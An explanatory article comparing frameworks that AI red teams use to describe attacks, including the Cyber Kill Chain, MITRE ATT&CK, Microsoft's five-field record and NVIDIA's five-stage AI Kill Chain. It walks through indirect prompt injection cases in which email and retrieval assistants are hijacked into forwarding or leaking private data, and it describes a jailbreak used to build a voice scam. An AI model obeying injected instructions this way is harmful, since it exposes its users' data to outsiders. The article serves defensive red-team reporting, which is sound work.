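# How AI red teams describe complete attacks: staged frameworks and report structures

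## What a complete attack description contains

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find and report weaknesses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming broadly as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The term is used more narrowly in conventional computer security. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a red team as pursuing an end objective without being detected, to show what a successful breach would do to the organisation.

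A red team delivers a set of findings, each of which reports one weakness, the evidence for it and its consequences. To show the consequences, the red team has to describe the whole attack, from the first input to the final harm. Companies, public bodies and academics have published several structures for such descriptions. Most of these structures borrow from two conventional security models that predate today's AI systems, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK.

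### An example: the email assistant

A company gives its staff a language model assistant that can read a user's mailbox, summarise messages and send mail. An outsider sends one employee an email that contains ordinary text and an instruction meant for the assistant. When the employee asks for a summary of the new mail, the assistant reads the email, follows the instruction as if the employee had given it, finds some private messages and forwards them to the outsider. NIST describes a similar case, in which a model inside an email client forwards certain emails to an inbox that the attacker controls.

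A complete attack description has four parts, all of which appear in the example. The input is the outsider's message and the route by which it reached the model. The changed behaviour is that the assistant follows the outsider's request instead of the employee's. The action is the search and the forwarding. The data exposure is that someone with no right to the private messages receives them.

The assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools for tasks such as sending email, running code or reading files. Each request the model sends to the connected software is a tool call, so the search and the forwarding are both tool calls. Retrieval is the step that fetches the new mail and adds it to the model's input before it answers. This step gives the outsider a way to influence the assistant, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST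 traces many weaknesses of these applications to that design and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

Prompt injection is placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them instead of its legitimate ones. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions in, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the system reads, as here. The type of injection affects who is harmed, and NIST points out that the victim of many indirect attacks is the user.

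A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Published sources use the term inconsistently. NIST's glossary limits it to attacks by the system's own user, but the same document lists jailbreaking among the techniques that an indirect injection can use. The email attack may not need a jailbreak, because forwarding mail is part of the assistant's ordinary work. A red team that reported it as a jailbreak would direct the engineers to the model's refusals, and improving those might not fix the vulnerability.

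A weakness is a property of the system that made a step of the attack possible, and the impact is the harm or change that the attack causes. The example has at least two weaknesses: the assistant does not distinguish an outsider's text from its user's instructions, and it can send mail to any address without asking. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, also allows one attack to have several weaknesses and several impacts. Its email example also starts with a hidden instruction in a scammer's message, but there the assistant shows the user a malicious link, so the harm depends on whether the user clicks and what the link leads to.

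### When the report contains only "prompt injection succeeded"

That sentence would be true of both email attacks, so a reader could not tell them apart. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all label. The practical problem is that some decisions require more detail than the sentence gives.

A complete description states who could carry out the attack. Far more people could carry out an attack that requires only the employee's address than one that requires an account on the system. NIST separates these cases by capability. An attacker with query access can put questions to the model, while one with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model will read. The assistant's permissions matter just as much, because an attacker can take far more through an assistant with full rights to the employee's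 mailbox than through one that sees only today's messages. If the description omits those permissions, "succeeded" could mean the loss of a single subject line or of years of correspondence.

Without a record of each step, the reader also cannot see where the company could have stopped the attack. The company might have filtered the message before the model read it, asked the employee to confirm before any mail left, or blocked the assistant from writing to unknown addresses. NIST accepts that current defences do not give full protection and suggests that designers may plan for injections that get through, for instance by using several models with different permissions. A team can judge such a design only if the finding records which permission the attack used and at which step.

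A success rate does not make up for leaving out an attack's consequences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Its staff tested agents built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In each trial, the agent had a legitimate task and met data that contained an attack. It counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task instead. The average success rate across five attacker tasks was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, because its consequences were much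 worse. A third task, running a malicious script, had both a high success rate and grave consequences.

The 57% average also depended on how hard the testers tried. When they repeated each attack 25 times, it rose to 80%. In a separate test in one of the simulated workplaces, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red teamers had developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now two years old and its percentages are out of date, but testing of agent hijacking continues. CAISI has also helped to analyse a public competition in which participants attacked 13 frontier models. For any model, readers can learn little about risk from a percentage reported without the task, the attack and the number of attempts.

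### The Cyber Kill Chain

Analysts of network break-ins had met a similar problem years earlier. In Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, three analysts at the US defence company Lockheed Martin argued that defenders should treat an intrusion as a progression through phases. They took the phrase "kill chain", a model that divides an attack into ordered stages, from US military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

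1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs a remote-access program, and the code that exploits a flaw, into a deliverable file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, typically by email attachment, website or USB drive.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, through a software flaw or through a user's mistake.
5. Installation: a backdoor gives the attacker a lasting presence.
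6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker steers it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker takes data out, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

An attacker must get through every stage in order, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain", and defenders can look for a place to intervene at each stage. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a matrix with the stages down the side and six kinds of defensive action across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, an intrusion detection system can detect the attack and a software patch can deny it.

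Hutchins and colleagues also used the stages to record evidence. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's response team caught three hostile emails. The first two came a day apart from the same sender address and exploited the same flaw in PDF software. The third came almost three weeks later, with a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw the vendor did not yet know about. When the analysts compared the three attempts stage by stage, they found an identical installer and backdoor in all three, and the same network address behind the second and third. They concluded that all three belonged to one campaign. Because the defences stopped every attempt, the row for actions on objectives is marked "N/A" each time. Hutchins and colleagues still want analysts to work out what a blocked attack would have done next, since a later attempt may get past the defence that stopped this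 one.

This is good evidence that a common set of stages helps people compare attacks, but weaker evidence that the chain improves defence, because it is one company's account of attempts it stopped, with no second team working without the chain for comparison.

The kill chain only partly fits the attack on the email assistant. The hostile message is delivery, the assistant's following of the instruction is a kind of exploitation, and the forwarding is an action on objectives. But the outsider installs nothing and runs no control server, because the assistant already has the access that a backdoor would have supplied. Lockheed Martin's *The Cyber Kill Chain*, the company's current summary, presents the model as identifying what adversaries must complete to reach their objective. The rule that a single mitigation breaks the chain therefore needs care, because even the best defence against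 installation won't stop an attack that can do without installation. The seven headings also have no place for the permission the assistant used or the amount of data that left.

### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK in 2013 as a catalogue of what intruders do once they are inside a Windows network. Strom and colleagues trace it to exercises on a live part of MITRE's network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The attackers used the catalogue to plan scenarios, and the defenders used it to measure their progress. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers enterprise networks after the October 2026 release. That release also added techniques concerned with AI. A sister catalogue,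 MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems themselves.

Tactic, technique and procedure are three levels of detail. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactic as the "why" of a step, or the attacker's goal, the technique as the "how", and the procedure as the specific way someone carried out the technique. For the last step of the email assistant attack, the tactic is to get data out, the technique is to misuse a mail function the assistant already has, and the procedure would be the exact message and sequence of tool calls in this one product. Separating these levels makes it possible to compare attacks by different red teams, which may use the same technique through quite different procedures. It also lets a red team publish the technique and withhold the procedure.

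Unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK provides names for individual actions. Strom and colleagues' main complaint about high-level models is that they do not clearly show what an attacker did at each point or how one action relates to another. This is only partly fair to Hutchins and colleagues, whose tables go down to single files and addresses but lack a standard vocabulary that another company could reuse.

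By design, ATT&CK does not put the steps of an attack in order. Its tactics have no fixed sequence and need not all occur in one intrusion because, as MITRE explains, an attacker's goals change along the way. A list of ATT&CK labels at the end of a finding therefore does not show which step came first or which step made the next one possible. ATT&CK also does not catalogue software flaws, for which Strom and colleagues refer readers to two other MITRE collections, CAPEC and CWE. They also warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist, since covering every technique is unrealistic.

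ATT&CK's labels can mislead a reader who comes from AI. The "Impact" tactic, which MITRE added in 2019, covers only attacks on the integrity or availability of systems and information. The stolen emails in the example are its impact in the ordinary sense, but ATT&CK would class them under exfiltration. Labels also change, so a finding that cites ATT&CK should give the version number. In April 2026, for example, MITRE split the enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month.

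### Risk lists, stage sequences and report templates

Published frameworks serve different purposes, so the email attack looks different in each. A list of risk types sorts attacks or harms into classes. A sequence of stages puts the events of one attack in order. A report template specifies which facts the writer must supply.

| Form | Published example | Entry for the email attack |
|---|---|---|
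| Risk list | NIST's classes of attacker goal | Privacy compromise, by indirect prompt injection |
| Stage sequence | The kill chain of Hutchins and colleagues | Delivery by email; exploitation when the assistant follows the instruction; forwarding as the action on objectives; installation and command and control empty |
| Report template | The fields of Bullwinkel and colleagues | System: email assistant. Actor: outsider who can send mail. Technique: indirect prompt injection. Weakness: no separation of outside text from user instructions. Impact: disclosure of private messages |

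NIST's list for generative AI has four attacker goals: disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. A red team can use the list to decide what to test and, afterwards, to count what it covered. But the list describes individual attacks poorly, because one technique can serve several goals and one attack can combine them. Indirect prompt injection appears under more than one goal, and NIST describes a blend of integrity and privacy attacks in which the attacker has the model obtain information and then leak it.

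A template has the opposite fault: a writer can fill in every field and still leave the order of events unclear, for example by listing two weaknesses without tying either to a step. ATT&CK is a vocabulary that writers can use inside a stage sequence or a template, so it belongs in none of the three rows. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it this way, mapping their techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS wherever possible.

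Attack descriptions tend to omit the assistant's own action or combine it with another step. The entry in the risk list covers the input and the exposure, but not the action between them. The kill chain puts the forwarding and the loss of data under one heading. Microsoft's form has no separate field for the tool call, so some people may record it under procedure and others under impact.

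## Microsoft's record of system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and in a January 2025 paper it published the scheme it uses to describe attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the scheme an ontology, meaning a set of components and the relations between them. In practice the components are used as fields in a form, and each of the paper's five case studies includes a completed form.

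### The five components

- System: the model or application under test, from end to end.
- Actor: the person or people whom the red team imitates.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the way the red team carried out the attack. Here the tactics are the attack's high-level stages, and the procedure lists the steps someone would need to reproduce it.
- Weakness: the vulnerability or vulnerabilities in the system that made the attack possible.
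- Impact: what the attack leads to, such as higher privileges for the attacker or harmful content.

An actor conducts an attack, which uses techniques, exploits a weakness in the system and creates an impact. An attack typically uses several tactics and techniques, and it may exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts. In one operation, Microsoft's red team found out which internal functions an application had. It then used an indirect prompt injection to get a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to take private user data. The application had at least two weaknesses, since it disclosed its internal functions and followed instructions from outside content. If each finding reports one weakness, this attack produced at least two findings.

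Microsoft's diagram of the scheme also shows mitigations, and one weakness may need more than one mitigation. The case studies have no field for them because the red team's job is only to identify risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This leaves repairs to the people who know the product best, but it also means a completed record does not show whether anyone has fixed the problem.

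### The operations behind it

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team conducted more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, AI apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants) 15%. About three quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model, which helps explain why the system field covers the whole application. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that teams will probably miss important vulnerabilities if they ignore the surrounding filters, databases and cloud services.

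In 2021 the team focused on application security. Later it tested increasingly for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as violent or illegal content, while still testing for data theft and leaked credentials. It needed a form that would suit both kinds of testing. When Microsoft announced the paper, it described the scheme as a cohesive way to interpret and share safety and security findings.

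The evidence for that is limited. The paper has five completed records from more than 80 operations, chosen by the team to show the range of its work. The team did not test whether the form helped readers understand findings. It has since carried out many more operations, including more than 100 in 2025 alone, 1.5 times as many as the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

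### Actors with no hostile intent

The actor in Microsoft's record can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In one case study, it is an average user of a text-to-image generator. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The weakness is model bias, and the impact is content that may reinforce gender stereotypes. In another case study, the team played distressed users, including people who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responded.

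A red team that imitated only attackers would miss failures like these. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, and they point out that most AI safety research assumes an adversary.

Attack terms fit these users badly, though. The chatbot record lists the role-play under the tactic "Defense Evasion", although a distressed person is not trying to evade anything. The mismatch arises because the actor field describes the person the red team imitates, while the tactics describe what the red team did. The two are much the same for a scammer but can be quite different for an ordinary user.

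Outside Microsoft, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) supports having an actor field. It criticises AI red teams for doing little practical threat modelling and recommends that they profile threat actors using intelligence and system usage data. Conventional red teams already model the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers. Microsoft's actor entries are much shorter than such profiles. The term "adversarial user", which appears in two of the five records, doesn't specify the person's knowledge, access or goals.

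### Planning from the impact backwards

Although the impact comes last in the record, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it when planning an operation. The team first identifies possible real-world harms, then works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack methods.

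For example, a red team examining the email assistant that forwards private messages would start with the harm of private mail reaching an outsider. It would then ask which of the assistant's abilities could cause this and who could trigger them. It would identify the mail function and the incoming message before choosing a technique.

To identify possible harms, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Some attacks work only on models capable enough to interpret them, so trying them on a small model would waste time. A small model may also contain too little information about weapons to need testing for that risk. But useful abilities can make a model easier to attack. In the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also make them more susceptible to jailbreaks.

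The setting can matter more than the model. In Microsoft's example, a language model that makes things up has very different consequences in a creative writing tool than in a tool that summarises patient records.

A team using this method cannot work backwards from a harm it has not thought of, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that anticipating real harms is often hard. They partly address this by looking at what new models can do and asking how someone might misuse those abilities. For example, their test of an automated scam began with the idea that the latest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots.

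### The scheme applied to an email assistant

The paper explains the scheme with the attack mentioned earlier, in which a scammer's email makes an assistant show the user a malicious link. Its components are:

- System: an email assistant built on a language model.
- Actor: a scammer, who sends the user an email.
- Technique: indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection.
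- Weakness: language models often struggle to distinguish system-level instructions from user data.
- Impact: this depends on the link, which could send out data or install malware.

The system entry shows that the attack only requires an assistant that can read and summarise mail. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages would stop the forwarding attack but not this one. The actor entry describes the attacker as an outsider who needs no account on the system.

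The weakness entry is less useful to an engineer because it describes language models in general and would fit almost any finding about indirect prompt injection. The product team cannot remove that weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. A more specific entry, such as "the assistant displays links without checking them", would give the team something to fix.

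The form also has no field for what the victim must do, which in this attack is to click the link. Someone deciding which problem to fix first would want to know that, but would have to find it in the description of the procedure or the impact.

### Two case studies side by side

The table gives the records for two very different findings, the automated scam and the video-processing application, and outlines the procedures.

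| Field | Automated scam | Video-processing application |
|---|---|---|
| System | State-of-the-art language model | Generative AI application that processes video |
| Actor | Scammer | Adversarial user |
| Tactics and techniques | Access to the model; evasion of its safeguards by a jailbreak | Reconnaissance by scanning; initial access through a public-facing application; privilege escalation through a software flaw |
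| Procedure | Overcome the model's refusal to take part in a scam, then connect it to speech software | Examine the application's services, send a malicious file and watch the response |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Server-side request forgery |
| Impact | A user is scammed | Unauthorised privilege escalation |

In the scam test, the team investigated whether someone could use a language model to talk people into risky behaviour. It gave the model persuasion tactics and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so the model could hold a spoken conversation.

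The system field lists only the language model, although the danger comes from combining the model with speech software. Only the procedure shows that the scam takes place by voice. The speech software works as intended, and the weakness field makes clear that the fault is in the model's training, which did not make it refuse reliably.

The impact entry, "a user is scammed", describes a harm that the system could cause. The team showed only that someone could build such a system, and the entry gives no estimate of how often people would fall for the scam. The record also has no field for the victim. In the email example the victim is the assistant's own user, but here the scammer operates the model and the victim is the person talking to it.

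In the other case, the video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video and audio. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, including to internal resources they cannot reach directly. An attacker could exploit the flaw by uploading a malicious video file. This involves no manipulation of a model, so an AI red team that tested only the model would have missed the flaw.

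This weakness entry is much more precise. It includes the flaw's number in MITRE's CWE collection, so an engineer at another company could look it up. "Insufficient safety training" has no such definition, and nobody can repair it by installing an update. But the video record omits that the component was out of date, which was the most important fact for the repair. That fact appears only in the accompanying text, along with the two mitigations. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources.

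The impact entry is again more definite than the evidence. It lists "unauthorized privilege escalation", while the text describes an attacker "potentially" reaching internal resources and gaining privileges. By contrast, the record for the distressed chatbot user lists "possible" effects on mental health. A reader comparing the three entries could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in what the team demonstrated.

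The scheme records safety findings and conventional security findings in the same form, so a reader can see who the actor was and where the weakness lay. It is much less helpful for judging which finding is worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that security vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and their severity is easy to assess. When a model produces harmful content, the red team may not know why the prompt worked or how likely it is to work again, and people may disagree about whether the content is harmful. The form has no field for the number of attempts or the success rate, so the two kinds of finding look equally certain.

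### Where the order of steps goes

The procedure is the only one of the five components meant to hold the steps of an attack, and the team writes it as free text. The video record has four numbered steps, which are easy to follow. The procedures for the chatbot and the image generator are single sentences, which is enough for such simple tests. But the scheme does not require writers to number the steps or to connect each one to a technique, a weakness or an impact. In the video record, the reader has to match the three tactics to the four steps.

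The tactics appear to be ordered, because the records number them and Bullwinkel and colleagues define a tactic as a high-level stage of an attack. But the team takes many of its labels from ATT&CK, so a reader who knows that catalogue might treat the numbered tactics as an unordered list.

This matters most when a red team publishes its findings, because the procedure is the field it has the best reason to withhold, and withholding it also removes the order of events. Without the procedure, a record of the three-step operation on internal functions would still list the techniques, the weaknesses and the loss of private data. Readers would not learn that the team had to discover the functions before it could obtain a script to run them, or that hiding the functions might have stopped the attack early.

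The paper presents the scheme as a step towards standard reporting and acknowledges that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. It encourages other red teams to use the components modularly, so a team could keep Microsoft's five fields and add a sequence of stages from another framework.

### What Microsoft has published since

Microsoft has since published a good deal about attacks on agents without revising the five components. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (April 2025) introduced a list of ways agents fail. The list separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those shared with other AI systems. It also describes each failure's effects and possible mitigations. Microsoft suggests that security staff use the list to devise kill chains for their tests, which makes it more useful for planning an attack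 than for recording one.

In June 2026 the red team added seven categories to this list, after a year of testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) provides the best evidence that the order of steps needs its own field. Red teamers most consistently exploited failures in human approval, the control that requires a person to confirm an agent's actions. In some attacks, no single step clearly called for review, although the combined result did. Similarly, in session context contamination, one of the new categories, an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, and no individual step sets off a safety control. Both findings concern the order of steps, which the 2025 record can hold only in its procedure field.

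Another new category covers agents that reveal their own tools or internal design. Microsoft considers such leaks mostly an embarrassment in a simple chatbot, but the later steps of many of the red team's most damaging attacks on agents depended on them. If a red team recorded the leak as a separate finding, it would probably rate the impact as minor, and a product team might reasonably fix the leak last. The post gives the frequency of these failures only in general terms, such as "very high frequency", so outsiders cannot work out what share of the attacks followed this pattern.

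Microsoft rates severity separately from the five-part record, in a document called the "Bug Bar" for AI. The Bug Bar defines categories and severity levels for common security vulnerabilities and content problems, and Microsoft has aligned it with the company's central list of AI risks.

More people outside Microsoft may soon produce findings. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced funding for 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists who can take part in red teaming. The announcement describes who will do the testing and what they will study but does not set a common format for their findings.

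## NVIDIA's five-stage AI Kill Chain

*Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published by NVIDIA's red team in September 2025, divides an attack on an AI application into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It also adds a loop for agents, called iterate/pivot. The framework mainly describes the order of events, which Microsoft's record leaves to a free-text field.

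The team's earlier scheme, which NVIDIA described in June 2023, split an assessment into reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. Managers could use it to assign each part to suitable specialists, but it did not put the events of an attack in sequence. NVIDIA presented the newer approach publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, reports that NVIDIA's Rich Harang described a defensive framework there modelled on the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's model of network intrusions. Harang advised designers to assume that prompt injection will happen, and the September post starts from the same principle.

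### The five stages and the evidence for each

NVIDIA explains what the attacker does at each stage and how to interrupt it, but doesn't specify what evidence would show that an attack reached a given stage. A red team has to work that out from the stage definitions.

During recon, the attacker maps the system. They look for routes by which their data could reach the model, and for the tools, software libraries and kinds of memory the application uses. They also look for its guardrails, the filters and rules that check what goes into or comes out of a model. Evidence of this stage is a specific fact about the system that the attacker learned and later used. A red team can take this from its own notes, but a company investigating a real attack may find no such evidence, because reading public documentation leaves no trace in the application's logs. NVIDIA's defences include removing revealing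 details from error messages.

At the poison stage, the attacker places hostile input where the model will process it. In machine learning, "poisoning" usually means tampering with training data. NVIDIA also uses the term for prompt injection, altered images and sound, and stickers or symbols that could mislead an autonomous vehicle. Typing a hostile request into a chatbot counts too. Evidence of this stage is a copy of the hostile content in one of the application's input sources, such as a mailbox or document database. NVIDIA recommends cleaning data from any source the public can write to before the application takes it in.

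The attack becomes active at the hijack stage, when the model processes the hostile input and produces output that serves the attacker, such as a false answer or a tool call with details the attacker chose. To show a hijack, a red team needs a record of output that the user did not ask for. The record is more convincing if the same request produces normal output without the hostile input. NVIDIA recommends checking that every tool call fits the user's original request.

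Persistence means that an attacker's influence lasts beyond a single exchange or session. It is evident when hostile content still affects the model later, without further action by the attacker. NVIDIA's stage covers content that remains in the current conversation, in one user's saved memories, in a database that many users share, or in an agent's own plan. Content in a conversation may disappear when the user closes it, while content in a shared database can affect people who have had no contact with the attacker. If a finding records only "persistence", the reader can't tell where the content remained. For shared data, NVIDIA suggests that a person approve any change that could affect other users.

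An attack reaches the impact stage when the hijacked output triggers an action that affects systems, data or users beyond the model. Evidence of this could be a changed file, an approved payment or private data on a machine the attacker controls. NVIDIA's defences at this stage include human approval before the application carries out a sensitive action.

As with Lockheed Martin's chain, an attack can skip stages and still cause harm. The attack on the email assistant needs little recon, and it needs no persistence if the outsider only wants to take messages once.

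### Placing hostile content and hijacking the model

Hostile content can sit in a system for weeks before a model reads it, and the person who triggers the attack is often not the attacker. In the email example, if the employee never asked the assistant for a summary, the hostile email would stay in the mailbox without hijacking the assistant.

Distinguishing the poison stage from the hijack stage also helps a company choose a fix. Filtering incoming messages addresses the poison stage, while keeping untrusted text apart from sensitive data addresses the hijack stage. NVIDIA points out that stopping the hijack protects connected systems even if hostile content has already entered. The distinction matters much less for direct prompt injection, where the model usually responds as soon as the attacker submits a prompt.

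Testing a whole attack at once can easily make the two stages hard to tell apart. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a research assistant that searches documents and the web, then writes a report. If a red team plants a hostile document and the report comes out normal, the team cannot tell whether the search ranked the document too low, a later sorting step dropped it, or the models that write the report resisted it.

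The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, avoided this by inserting hostile text directly into the search results, as if the assistant had already retrieved it. They then measured its effects at three later points, when the assistant summarised its sources, reviewed the summary and finished the report. They wrote 22 scenarios, paired each with 21 attacks and ran every pair five times, which produced 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. In scenarios with hostile search results, the user asked for something harmless, such as a report on cystic fibrosis.

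This design gives much better information about the hijack than a test of the whole attack would. But its success rates would tend to overstate the chance that a complete attack succeeds, because a real attacker also has to get the document into the database and get the search to select it. Ghosh and colleagues released logs of 10,796 runs, including intermediate steps, so other researchers can follow what happened inside the assistant.

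The five stages don't include a separate one for retrieval. The poison stage ends when the attacker's content is in place, and the hijack stage begins when the model takes it in. If a red team reports "poison succeeded, hijack failed", the model may have resisted the content or may never have received it. Readers can tell which only if the red team also records whether the application retrieved the content.

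### How outputs cause the impact

NVIDIA writes of impact that "The AI model itself often cannot cause impact; its outputs do." A language model produces text, and other software acts on that text, as the mail software does in the email attack. A company can therefore limit the harm by restricting that software, even if the model is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* had already made this argument in February 2025. In the team's experience, most of the risk in an agent system comes from the tools it can use. If none of those tools can do anything sensitive, the main danger is misinformation, however complex the system is.

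Misinformation is hard to place in the kill chain. NVIDIA lists it as a form of hijack, but its examples of impact are changes to systems, financial transactions, data exfiltration and messages sent in someone else's name. A user who acts on a false medical answer can be harmed without any connected software doing anything. A red team could record this case under impact, since NVIDIA's definition mentions effects on users, but the defences at this stage mostly concern tools and data flows. Microsoft's test of how a chatbot answers distressed users would be hard to describe using the kill chain for the same reason.

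Data exfiltration appears under both hijack and impact. At the hijack stage, the model puts sensitive data into its output in a form meant to leave the system, and at the impact stage the data leaves. A red team that has seen only the output has shown a hijack. It shouldn't report a leak until it has evidence that the data reached someone not entitled to it.

How serious an action is also depends on the agent's permissions. Silverfort's *The identity layer missing from the AI kill chain* praises NVIDIA's framework but argues that it leaves out whose identity an agent uses and whose authority it acts under. In Silverfort's hypothetical example, a finance assistant has permission to approve small payments. An attacker changes what the assistant counts as small, and it approves larger transfers without exceeding its technical permissions.

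Silverfort sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and NVIDIA does recommend giving tools as few permissions as possible. But the argument is a fair criticism of the stages, because a red team could fill in all five without recording which permissions the attack used.

### The iterate/pivot loop

In a simple application, an attack may end after one hijack. An agent that plans its own work can give the attacker more opportunities, so NVIDIA adds a loop from persist back to poison. The attacker might use the hijacked agent to plant hostile content in more data sources to reach other users. They might also replace the agent's goals with their own, or have it collect new instructions each time it repeats its work. NVIDIA calls this last option command and control, which is also the name of a stage in Lockheed Martin's chain.

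To show that an attack used the loop, a red team would need evidence that the hijacked agent helped start another round, for example by writing hostile content into a second database. If the original content just works twice, that is ordinary persistence. NVIDIA's defences include requiring human approval for actions that would change what the agent can do or reach.

How far an attacker can use the loop depends on how freely the system runs. NVIDIA has a scale of autonomy with four levels:

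- Level 0: one request leads to one call to one model.
- Level 1: one request leads to several calls in a fixed order.
- Level 2: a model can choose between paths, but only at fixed points.
- Level 3: a model decides freely which tools to use and can revise its own plan.

Engineers can list every path through a system at Levels 1 and 2 because no path loops back. At Level 3 they generally cannot, and hostile content that enters at one step may spread to any later step. NVIDIA does not treat a higher level as more dangerous in itself. A Level 3 agent without sensitive tools may carry fairly little risk if the application checks its output before using it.

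The loop also makes attacks harder to report. NVIDIA's diagram puts impact after persist and outside the loop, but an agent could cause harm on every pass. If a red team writes one entry per stage, readers cannot tell whether the agent leaked data immediately or only after planting content in another source. That difference affects how much time a defender would have had to notice the attack.

### NVIDIA's example: an application that leaks its documents

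NVIDIA illustrates the stages with an application that answers questions by retrieving documents. One model converts text into a form the application can search by meaning, another reorders the search results, and a language model writes the answer. The database contains valuable internal information behind access controls, along with comments from a developer forum where outsiders can post.

1. Recon: The attacker reads the documentation and experiments with the application, and learns that it stores both internal information and forum comments. NVIDIA gives no mitigation at this point in the example, but its general advice is to limit access and reveal less in error messages.
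2. Poison: The attacker publishes a forum post containing instructions for the model, and the application copies the post into its database. The mitigation is to clean and filter forum content before adding it.
3. Hijack: Another user asks about a related topic, so the application retrieves the post together with internal documents. The model follows the attacker's instructions and prepares the documents' contents to leave the system. To prevent this, the application could process forum text and internal documents in separate calls to the model.
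4. Persist: The post stays in the database, where later questions can trigger it again. If the application logs the sources it uses for each answer, staff have a better chance of finding and removing the post.
5. Impact: When the application displays the answer, the data goes to a server that the attacker controls. The mitigation is to block the application's web page from contacting servers the company does not trust.

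The attacker does nothing extra to achieve persistence, because the application stores the post as part of its normal operation. Persistence also begins at step 2, before any model has read the post. The numbering therefore doesn't exactly match the order of events, even in NVIDIA's own example, and a red team that needs a precise timeline would have to add dates or times.

The attack does not use the iterate/pivot loop. NVIDIA classes the application as Level 1 on its autonomy scale because it follows a fixed process and the model cannot choose another tool or revise a plan. Not all retrieval systems are Level 1, and NVIDIA gives one of its own designs for business document retrieval as an example of Level 2. A red team would need to check how a particular application works before ruling out the loop.

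The example shows how an outsider with no access to the internal documents can obtain some of them through another user's question, and it shows several places where the company could have intervened. It doesn't establish how much would leak. The model exposes the documents retrieved for one question, which may be far fewer than the whole database, though later questions could expose others. NVIDIA also doesn't specify whether the application limits retrieval to documents each user may see, which would affect how much the attacker could gain from any one victim.

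NVIDIA recommends separating trusted data from untrusted data at the hijack, persist and impact stages. A company that counts its defences by stage might count this one three times, even though a single mistake in the separation could weaken protection at all three stages.

### The evidence behind the example

NVIDIA created both the framework and the example that illustrates it. The company does not name a real application, give a number of attempts, or report a success rate for the attack or any mitigation. The example can show that the stages fit an attack chosen to explain them, but not how often such an attack works or whether red teams would divide less tidy attacks the same way.

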